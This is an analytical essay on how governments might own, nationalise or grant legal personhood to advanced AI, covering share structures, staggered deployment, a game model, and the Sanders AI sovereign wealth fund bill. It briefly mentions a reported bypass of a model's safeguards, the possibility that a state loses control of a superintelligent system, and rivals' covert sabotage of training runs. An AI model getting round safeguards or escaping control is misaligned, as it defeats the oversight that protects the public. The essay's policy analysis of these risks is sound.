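# Public ownership, nationalisation and legal personhood: how states might respond to advanced AI

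## What it means to own an AI system

Governments that expect advanced artificial intelligence to reshape their economies disagree about who ought to own it. Private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, own most of the leading systems today. These firms are called frontier companies because they train the most capable AI models of their time. Some politicians and scholars want the public to hold shares in these companies, or the state to build its own systems. Others want the state to take the companies over. A separate debate about legal personhood concerns whether a business run by AI systems should have legal standing in its own name and, more radically, whether certain AI systems should be entities that nobody may own. Countries will face these choices at different times because advanced AI comes into use in some places months or years before others, or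 on better terms, a pattern known as staggered deployment.

All of these proposals turn on the word "own", and their authors do not all mean the same thing by it.

### What there is to own

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and the copy works as well as the original, so someone whose model is taken may still have a copy, unlike someone whose factory is taken. Once a developer has published the weights, no later owner can withdraw them.

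Chips and data centres are more ordinary property. They are located in a particular country, and they often belong to someone other than the developer whose models run on them. According to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026), SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to lease its Colossus data-centre clusters to Anthropic, which owes $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 unless either side ends the deal sooner. A government that took over Colossus would not gain legal title to Anthropic's models, though it might find a copy on the disks. If it took over Anthropic instead, it would own the models but would also take on the payments for the leased data centres.

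The legal scholar Henry Hansmann describes a firm as an entity that owns assets in its own name and is the common party to many contracts with employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), he treats shareholders as the owners of the firm, while some economists have held that they own only their shares. On either view, the company owns the model's weights. Someone with a tenth of the shares has no right to a tenth of the model, or even to look at it.

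This separation matters most when somebody has to pay. Under limited liability, a company's creditors can ordinarily claim only against the company's assets, so shareholders lose at most what they put in. Hansmann considers a second rule more basic, which he calls entity shielding: the company's creditors have a claim on its assets ahead of its shareholders' personal creditors. Under the ordinary rules, a state that bought a fifth of a frontier company would be treated like any other investor. If the company's model did more damage than the company was worth, the state could lose its stake, but the victims could not recover the rest from the state.

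### Control and money

Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to take its net earnings. Control rights include votes, board seats and vetoes, while rights to the earnings are called cash-flow rights. Hansmann's reason for giving both to the same people is that those who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little incentive to maximise them. Most firms combine the two. In a nonprofit, the directors have control but nobody may take the surplus, so Hansmann calls it ownerless, or self-owned.

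OpenAI and Anthropic have both deliberately separated the two rights. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement the company announced in October 2025. At that point, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the operating company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. But the Foundation alone appoints every member of the operating company's board, and it can replace them at any time. Microsoft appoints none, despite its slightly larger stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, drew attention to the special Class N share behind this power, which would leave the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold its whole 26%.

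Anthropic's plan, in its 2026 filing for a first public sale of shares, is more elaborate. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists five classes of stock. Class T belongs to an independent trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board; it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Class F belongs to a vehicle of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither class carries any economic rights. The public would buy Class A, and all Class A holders together would have the other 49.9% of the general vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The co-founders also hold Class A shares personally, more than 240 million each, so they are hardly indifferent to the price. Nor is the design permanent: KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes provisions for the day when most of the founders have gone and their special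 stock with them. (Anthropic has a Class N too. It is for business partners and carries no general vote, so it does roughly the reverse of OpenAI's.)

Share classes are one of three standard devices that *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* describes for keeping control of a company while holding a minority of the cash-flow rights. Another is cross-ownership, in which companies in a group hold one another's shares. The third is a pyramid, in which an investor might own 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of an AI developer. The investor can outvote everyone else at both levels, but has a claim on only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, of the developer's profits. Another 51% layer would reduce the claim to about 13%.

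*Incentives vs. Control*, which examines a large sample of US companies with two classes of stock, found that firm value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their voting rights, which is consistent with insiders entrenching themselves. This is a correlation, and firm value measures what a company is worth to its investors. Trustees who want votes so that they can put safety ahead of profit would expect to give up some of that value. Still, investors will probably pay less for shares in a company where someone else, including a government, holds the votes.

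A government can therefore ask for a right to dividends or a say over what a model may do without asking for both. Non-voting shares would provide the first, and a veto or a security order would provide the second.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor trace the word "person" to *persona*, the mask of a Roman actor, which came to mean someone's role in a legal dealing, such as debtor, owner or plaintiff. They describe two views of legal personhood. On the singularist view, a single right or duty is enough to make something a person. On the cluster view, personhood is a large bundle of powers and protections, and different persons hold different parts of it. The parts that matter most here are the power to own property, make contracts and sue, exposure to lawsuits,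 and protection against harm.

A company has most of these. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be liable for its debts, always acting through human officers, but it cannot marry or have a parent, and EU data protection law gives it no rights. Children have a different set. The law protects them and lets them own things, but a guardian must make contracts or go to court on their behalf. Legal theorists call a sane adult an active person and an infant a passive one, because an infant holds rights without exercising any legal powers.

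The Whanganui River is a stranger example than either of these. New Zealand's Parliament declared it a legal person in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, as part of a settlement of Māori claims against the Crown. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, call this the first legislation in the world to make a river a legal person, and note that the river can now sue those who harm it. Because the river cannot act for itself, Parliament created an office of two people to act in its name. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and a minister nominates the other. The office is responsible for the river's liabilities, and the two office-holders are not personally liable if they act in good faith within their functions.

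The river also holds title, in its own name, to most of the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own. Nobody may sell, give away or mortgage that land while it remains part of the bed, although leases of under 35 years are allowed. Other people's existing property rights in the river continued as before, and the transfer created no property in the water. Parliament had to settle each of these points in its own clause, because declaring the river a person did not settle them.

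Some theorists doubt that the river is a person. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that rivers and temple idols are not legal persons, even if a legislature declares that they are, because they lack "ultimate value". He thinks people can have duties concerning a river but cannot owe those duties to it. Having ultimate value is close to being what philosophers call a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. An AI system with ultimate value could be a passive person, like an infant. A system without it could be a person only by doing things that active persons do, such as bearing legal duties or making contracts, and Kurki thinks it would not need to really understand what it signs.

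### Persons that somebody owns

Legal personhood does not determine whether something can be owned. Human beings are legal persons and cannot be owned, but a company is also a legal person, and its shareholders own it, trade it and can vote to dissolve it.

Before the Civil War, the law of the American South treated enslaved people as property but also held them criminally responsible for their acts. Kurki describes this as a purely onerous form of legal personhood, one that carries burdens without rights. A nonprofit corporation, by contrast, is a legal person with no owner in Hansmann's sense, although people still control it. The open sea has no owner and is not a legal person.

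An AI system could have legal protections and still be owned. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. If the robots do have ultimate value, such a law would give them rights, but he doubts that it would make them persons, since animals have similar protections and remain property. He thinks the robots would probably be persons if nobody could own them and they had such far-reaching protections that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide. Freedom from ownership is then one of several ingredients of personhood for such robots, although companies are legal persons even though they are owned.

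If a legislature gives legal personality to a company run by AI systems, both the company and the systems can still be owned. Shareholders may own the company, and the company or a supplier may own the model that runs it. Conversely, a law could forbid anyone to own a certain AI system and still deny it the power to hold money or sign contracts. Someone would then have to act for it, as a guardian does for a child, and would have considerable control over a system they did not own.

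AI systems are not currently legal persons under US law. Companies own them as property and license their use to customers. The law treats an AI system as a tool, like the pen a person signs with. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to keep treating AI systems this way unless legislators intervene, and they find EU regulation generally resistant to change. A few US states have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, while a 2026 bill in Argentina would create a category of automated company in which AI systems run the ordinary business.

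### The options side by side

The table describes seven policies in terms of the two ownership rights and liability. Public AI here means models, data or computing power that public bodies build, own and offer. Soft nationalisation means the state gains control through contracts, orders, security rules or minority stakes but leaves ownership where it was. The entries describe the simplest version of each policy, and a statute could change any of them.

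| Option | Who controls | Who gets the money | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership under regulation | The company's board and those who elect it, within legal limits | Shareholders, after tax | The company; shareholders risk only what they invested |
| Public stake | The board, as before; the state has whatever votes its shares carry | Shareholders, including the state or a public fund | The company; the state risks its stake |
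| Public AI | The public body that builds or runs the system | The public body, or users through low prices | The public body, as far as the law lets people sue it |
| Soft nationalisation | The state on matters that its contracts, orders or vetoes cover; managers on the rest | Mostly private shareholders | The company, with room for dispute where it followed orders |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state, once it has paid any compensation due to the former owners | The state, or the company it now owns |
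| Automated company | AI systems day to day; shareholders or members if the law gives them votes | Shareholders or members | The company, up to its own assets, plus anyone the law names |
| Non-ownable status | A guardian or trustee, or the system itself | No owner; the law must direct any income | Unsettled: a guardian, an insurer, a fund or the system |

Actual schemes will fit more than one row. A government might take shares and a veto in the same deal, which would be both a public stake and a step towards soft nationalisation. Some people want the state to have control without profit, and Anthropic's trust already has that kind of control within a private company.

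The last cell of the table is the least settled. Kurki points out that a court can order an AI system to pay compensation only if the system can own property. A legislature that made a system non-ownable and did not let it own property would have to name somebody else to pay for the harm the system did.

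## Why countries at different stages of AI deployment respond differently

How early a country gets access to the strongest AI models affects what it can hope to gain from owning shares in AI companies, building its own systems, taking companies over or creating new kinds of legal person. In 2026, several governments learned that a foreign government could suddenly cut off access to an AI model.

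### Who gets the strongest models first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group of mostly American companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against it. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank. According to ORF Middle East, a minister in Singapore told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume they would get early access to every frontier model.

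On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everybody to comply. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU had received an offer of access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

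Foreign governments cannot easily find out what would get them into such a group. A June executive order created a voluntary government review of models, lasting up to 30 days, before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. In August the administration reportedly finalised a fuller framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

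This kind of delay is new. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, and the paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. But delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe late. The European public has therefore mostly had the same models as the American public, at about the same time. The newer gap is in access to models that developers or officials consider too dangerous to sell openly, and the main obstacle to getting those is now the US government.

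A country outside the chosen group can still download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

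These figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting services, and a poor host would make the gap look too big. A gap of four to eight months seems a fair estimate for 2026.

Running a downloaded model takes chips, which are distributed much less evenly. According to Epoch AI's incomplete count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

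American control also extends to chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was already late and could slip into 2027 or beyond. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, releases a major model every six months, but might take more than a year between releases if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both companies have published the weights of leading models, so the open-weight lag may well grow again.

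### Four pressures on governments

Staggered deployment puts governments under four kinds of pressure, which bear on different countries and favour different policies.

The most straightforward difference is who receives the profits. When a Spanish bank replaces some of its staff with an American model, it pays the American developer, whose shareholders keep any remaining profit and which the US government can tax. Spain benefits from the bank's savings, but it has to support the unemployed clerks and cannot easily tax the developer's profit. In the leading country, there is pressure to share that profit more widely. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would give shares to the public, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its equity. A follower country cannot pass a law to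 take part ownership of a company in California, but it can tax sales at home, buy shares at the market price, or ask for equity in domestic developers that use public money. The distribution of profits therefore makes a public stake more likely in the leading country, and smaller stakes in domestic companies more likely elsewhere.

Fear of military disadvantage has a different effect, making the US and Chinese governments each want assured access to their own companies' best models and a veto over who else gets them. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese planners cannot see how far this has gone, so they have to prepare for the worst. American planners worry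 about theft and a Chinese breakthrough.

This favours soft nationalisation in countries that have frontier companies, with outright nationalisation held in reserve. The Cairo Review expects Washington to escalate in stages: first reporting and testing, then permission for certain releases, then classified work and priority access to chips. It names four events that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a big advance that officials learn of too late, heavy military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad. A country with no frontier company has nothing to take over, and its best hope is usually an alliance with a country that has one.

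Countries that rely on foreign AI also fear being cut off, even if they have not lost access themselves. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts about 46 countries putting government money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. The June order cannot have caused all of these projects, since many must predate it, but the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty called it "another wake-up call". This fear favours public AI in countries that can afford it.

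Building AI at home reduces a country's dependence on others less than it seems to. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that a domestically hosted model may still rely on foreign chips, software tools and updates. The AI Now Institute adds that the chipmaker Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" and sells the hardware for it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* defends owning computing power on the more modest ground that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's supply. For poorer countries, an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, may be the practical option.

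Countries without a frontier AI company, great wealth or a large market can still change their laws, which requires little money. Companies can often choose where to register, so the first country to permit something that others forbid, such as a company without human managers, may gain fees, taxes and work for its lawyers. Such countries therefore have a reason to regulate leniently and grant legal personality to automated companies. The advantage may not last, since a neighbour can copy a statute in a few months and offer easier terms. Even the United States, the leader in AI, faces some of this pressure. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government does not support it enough. But a company can move its registration more easily than its hardware, and American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are.

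### A two-country game

A simple two-country game with invented numbers shows how the length of the lead could change these choices. The leading country can share or restrict access to its best models. The follower can buy access, build its own system or try to attract companies with lenient laws.

The follower gets 10 points from AI as good as the leader's, and loses half a point for each month its AI is behind. To buy access, the follower gives the leader 3 points, and if the leader then cuts off access, the follower ends up with 0. Building its own system also uses up 3 points, and that system is behind by the full length of the lead. Courting companies earns the follower 4 points if the leader shares and 2 if it restricts, because the companies then bring weaker models. The leader earns 2 points from sales to those companies if it shares. If it restricts, it sells nothing but gains one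 point of security for every three months of lead.

Each cell of the table gives the leader's points and then the follower's.

| Follower's choice | 3-month lead, leader shares | 3-month lead, leader restricts | 18-month lead, leader shares | 18-month lead, leader restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access | 3, 7 | 1, 0 | 3, 7 | 6, 0 |
| Builds its own | 0, 5.5 | 1, 5.5 | 0, −2 | 6, −2 |
| Courts companies | 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 6, 2 |

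When the leader is 3 months ahead, the follower does best to buy if the leader shares, for 7 points, and to build if the leader restricts, for 5.5. The leader does best to share with a follower that buys, since 3 points from sales outweigh 1 point from security, and to restrict against one that builds, since it has no sales to lose. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which the leader shares and the follower buys, and one in which the leader restricts and the follower builds.

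Both countries prefer the outcome with sharing, but mistrust can prevent it. If the follower puts the probability that the leader will restrict access at *p*, buying is worth 7(1 − *p*) on average, while building is worth 5.5 for certain. Building is therefore better once *p* exceeds 1.5/7, or about 21%. One short cut-off could easily push the follower's estimate of *p* above that level.

With an 18-month lead, restriction is worth 6 points to the leader, more than it could earn from any sale, so it restricts regardless of what the follower does. The follower's own system would now be so far behind that building it would cost more than it is worth. The only stable outcome is that the leader restricts and the follower courts companies, which earns the follower 2 points.

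For a follower that could not see the leader's reasoning, courting is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, so buying remains the better choice until the chance of restriction reaches 60%. The longer lead makes the follower willing to run a greater risk of losing access, even though it also makes the leader more likely to cut it off.

Once its lead passes nine months, the leader would rather restrict than sell, and once the lead passes ten months, a follower facing restriction would rather court than build. A richer follower, or one that valued independence for its own sake, would keep building for longer.

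Open-weight models would change the result. Suppose the follower can run a published model that is four months behind the frontier, at a cost of 2 points. It gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 whatever the leader does, so it would no longer respond to restriction by courting companies, even if its own developers were 18 months behind. Restriction would also bring the leader less security. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, makes roughly this point in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), saying that Chinese models, especially open ones, will be an attractive back-up for some uses. The follower can rely on open models only as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones and it has the chips to run them.

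### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

The follower in this game cannot hurt the leader, but a military rival might be able to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

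*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its argument on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built it first might gain a decisive military advantage, or it might lose control of the system. Either outcome could threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The rival can spy on the developers, secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on power supplies or chips, and in the extreme bomb the data centres. If every major power knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading states.

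Rivals would most readily interpret a secret, state-run crash programme as a bid for dominance, which is an argument against nationalising AI development in that way. But a private company probably cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, so the threat from rivals also gives the state a reason to take charge of the company's security.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to strike beforehand, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is. The Cairo Review argues that even AI that can improve itself would not arrive in one unmistakable event like the first atomic test. If the decisive advance were a better training method, it might happen inside an ordinary commercial data centre with no visible sign outside. Governments also misread each other.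 In the Cairo Review's account, Chinese analysts take Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that American companies serve the state, while American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised. A government that mistakes ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance could start a war over it.

Sabotage may also achieve little. The leader can keep copies of its weights in many places and rebuild a damaged data centre. Each attack might gain the rival some months, so it would have to attack repeatedly, and every attack on American or Chinese soil would risk retaliation from a nuclear power. The leader may not believe a threat of sabotage. If it does, it may hide its work and speed up. Proposals for making the stand-off safer include agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack, making projects easier to inspect and putting data centres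 far from cities, but these measures need some trust between the rivals.

Defenders of the theory can answer that deterrence does not have to be certain, and that covert sabotage is much cheaper than a missile. That seems right for small acts of sabotage, which might slow a rival without provoking a war, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to expect that no state will try for dominance. The November chip rule is a milder way to slow a rival, using control over supply instead of an attack, but that option is open mainly to the country that already leads.

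### Six cases

**The United States** broadly behaves like a leader under pressure from profits and military fear. The government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, politicians are discussing stakes in AI companies, and officials increasingly decide who may use the strongest models. But in the game, a leader with a short lead should share, and the American lead was short. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that China was about six months behind. Washington restricted access anyway, then changed its mind within three weeks, though the lead can hardly have changed in that time. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an open letter against the restrictions from more than 100 American and allied experts.

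The game also treats the leader as a single decision-maker, which the US government is not. In announcing the November rule, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies.

**China** has neither taken over its leading developers nor kept their models secret, which suggests that military fear is not decisive. The Cairo Review explains that Beijing can already steer companies through model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and that a takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. Publishing weights makes commercial sense for companies that are behind, because it attracts foreign users who worry about an American cut-off. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework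 means for China* (2026) reports that Washington's August framework does not restrict open models after release, including Chinese ones. Beijing may still come to restrict such releases, as Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes both governments as tightening control over frontier models.

**India** fits the prediction that large followers build. Its government pays for computing power and supports domestic developers. Kalash also mentions reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return for public support. This is not established policy, and Kalash doesn't specify the size of the stake. If it happens, it will show that a government can want a stake in a company that isn't at the frontier, provided it has given the company something it could not easily get elsewhere.

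**The European Union** is pursuing both buying and building. In 2025, well before the cut-off, it was planning to spend €20 billion on large public data centres. In 2026 it negotiated for Mythos and then joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting its access. It has been much less willing to court companies by relaxing its rules. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes an EU representative as saying that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Because its market is so large, the EU can hope to get models without making concessions on its laws, which a small country usually cannot.

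**The Gulf states** have no leading developer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they mainly offer energy and capital rather than lenient law. Their sovereign wealth funds can buy shares in foreign companies and collect profits that their governments could never tax, an option that poorer followers lack. They are still exposed to American decisions. An Emirati official told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed.

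**Argentina** best fits the prediction about favourable law. It has no frontier company, and its 2026 bill would offer automated companies a legal form of their own. But in the game, a follower courts companies only when the lead is long and the leader restricts access, and Argentina's bill appeared when open-weight models were only months behind. India, which also has no frontier company, has spent its money on computing power instead. Argentina's government already favoured deregulation for reasons unrelated to AI, which probably explains the bill at least as well as how far the country is behind in AI.

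## The case for giving the public shares in AI companies

The most detailed plan so far for a public stake in AI companies is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 as bill S. 4825. Under the bill, a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns) would hold half of every large AI company in the country.

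### Why the public, and why shares

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models out of other people's work. A language model learns from books, journalism, computer code and conversations, which the companies mostly used without permission or payment. Sanders based his bill on a tax proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who see public ownership partly as compensation for this use.

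Ilya Somin, another law professor, objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that houses and refrigerators also rest on inherited knowledge, so the argument would justify confiscating almost anything. If a company copied a novel illegally, he says, the novelist should sue for damages. His objection has some force, because owing novelists compensation does not mean owing it to everyone. But AI companies, unlike refrigerator designers, needed to copy millions of people's writing to build their products. Most of those people contributed too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, so a collective payment may be the only compensation they could get. Even so, the argument gives no reason to set the public's share at half.

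A better argument is that public shares in AI companies would work rather like insurance against the disruption AI causes. If companies use AI to cut their payrolls, the government loses taxes on wages just as more people need its help. The shares would probably be worth most in that situation. If AI disappoints, they will be worth little, but more people will have kept their jobs.

Shares may also capture gains that a profits tax misses. A company can be worth a trillion dollars while reporting a loss, because investors expect large profits later, and it can move some of its profits to countries with lower taxes. A shareholder, by contrast, has a claim on the value of the whole company. The economist Dean Baker has argued for replacing the corporate tax with government shareholdings. Avi-Yonah (2026) explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that Baker sees the 21%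 tax as already a partnership, because the government takes 21% of profits and shares in losses by letting companies deduct past losses from later profits.

Some supporters care at least as much about votes as about money. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think the main question is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate.

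### What the Senate bill would do

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the bill would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

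A company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. An investor who previously owned 10% would own 5%. The company would hand over no cash and keep all its models and chips.

The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including those that carry votes but no financial rights. At Anthropic, where a trust's special shares elect most of the board, the fund would get as many of those shares as the trust has. That would presumably end the trust's power to choose a board majority by itself. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would need only a little support from private shareholders to pass one.

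After what Sanders calls a one-time tax, the company would still have to give the fund a free share for every new share it issued, including shares it gives to employees as pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half owned by the fund, sells $30 billion of new shares to investors. It must give the fund the same number of shares. The company is now worth $1.03 trillion, so the fund's half has gained $15 billion at the expense of the existing private shareholders. Frontier companies often raise money to pay for computing power, and this rule would push them to borrow it rather than sell shares.

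Companies that do business other than AI would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The new AI company could not lend to other kinds of business, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them, and no company engaged in other business could hold a stake in it. Read literally, this would make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI. Axios compares separating AI from the rest of a technology company to separating online from offline business in 1998. The drafting is unclear about when a company that misses the deadline would owe the tax, since one clause delays the tax until the split is complete and the next imposes it at the deadline.

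Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. No more than four could belong to one party, but if the same party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies or work for one within five years of leaving.

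The commission would use the fund's votes to put as many of its representatives as possible on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

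The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education or housing. But Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it, so the bill alone would not entitle anyone to a payment.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion at current valuations and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct if the fund pays out 5 per cent of its value, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

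The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the press release does not list the companies. It implies that they are worth $14 trillion in total. *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, values a half stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, enough for less than $370 a person. The bill covers many more than seven companies, which may explain much of the difference. But both figures use market prices that investors set when they did not expect to lose half their votes to directors with other goals.

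Finding the cash is a bigger problem. Shares of the same class earn the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is 5% of their total value, and many of them pay no dividend. If they paid 1% on average, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects dividends to provide the money, although he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. According to Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, when reporters asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, he replied, "We will see what happens". He added that the public could not lose, because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

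The fund might sell some shares instead. Roll Call and Axios report that the bill forbids this, but the U.S. Senate text says only that no payout "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the shares. That seems to stop Congress from forcing a sale, but it may not stop the commission from choosing one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz assume in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell shares regularly and keep its influence because its stake would be so large.

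It could do so for some years. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after 10 years and 18% after 20. Avi-Yonah warns that such sales could eventually leave no revenue, but that depends on share prices. If the price rose by a little over 5% a year, the fund's value would hold steady as its percentage stake fell, though the public would still lose voting power.

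Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares. But taxpayers would have to repay the debt if share prices collapsed, and Sanders could no longer promise that the public would lose nothing. The fund's directors could press for dividends, although a company that paid out money it needed for chips would have to raise it again.

Axios also asks whether the levy would take money from the ordinary Americans it is supposed to help, since pension funds own shares in these companies. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per American, and savers would lose half the value of any shares they hold in the companies covered. People with less than about $41,000 in such shares would therefore come out ahead. That probably includes most Americans, but someone with a large retirement account could lose money.

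### How large a payment could AI support?

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI must become before a government can fund a large payment to everyone. In the model, machines can do a fixed share of the economy's tasks, and better AI makes them more productive at those tasks. The owners of the machines earn more as a result, and the public captures some of that income through taxes, shareholdings or other claims. If everything else stays the same, the productivity required is proportional to

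(*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*)))^0.66

where *b* is the payment as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the share of AI income that the public captures, and *c* is the share that operating and compliance costs use up.

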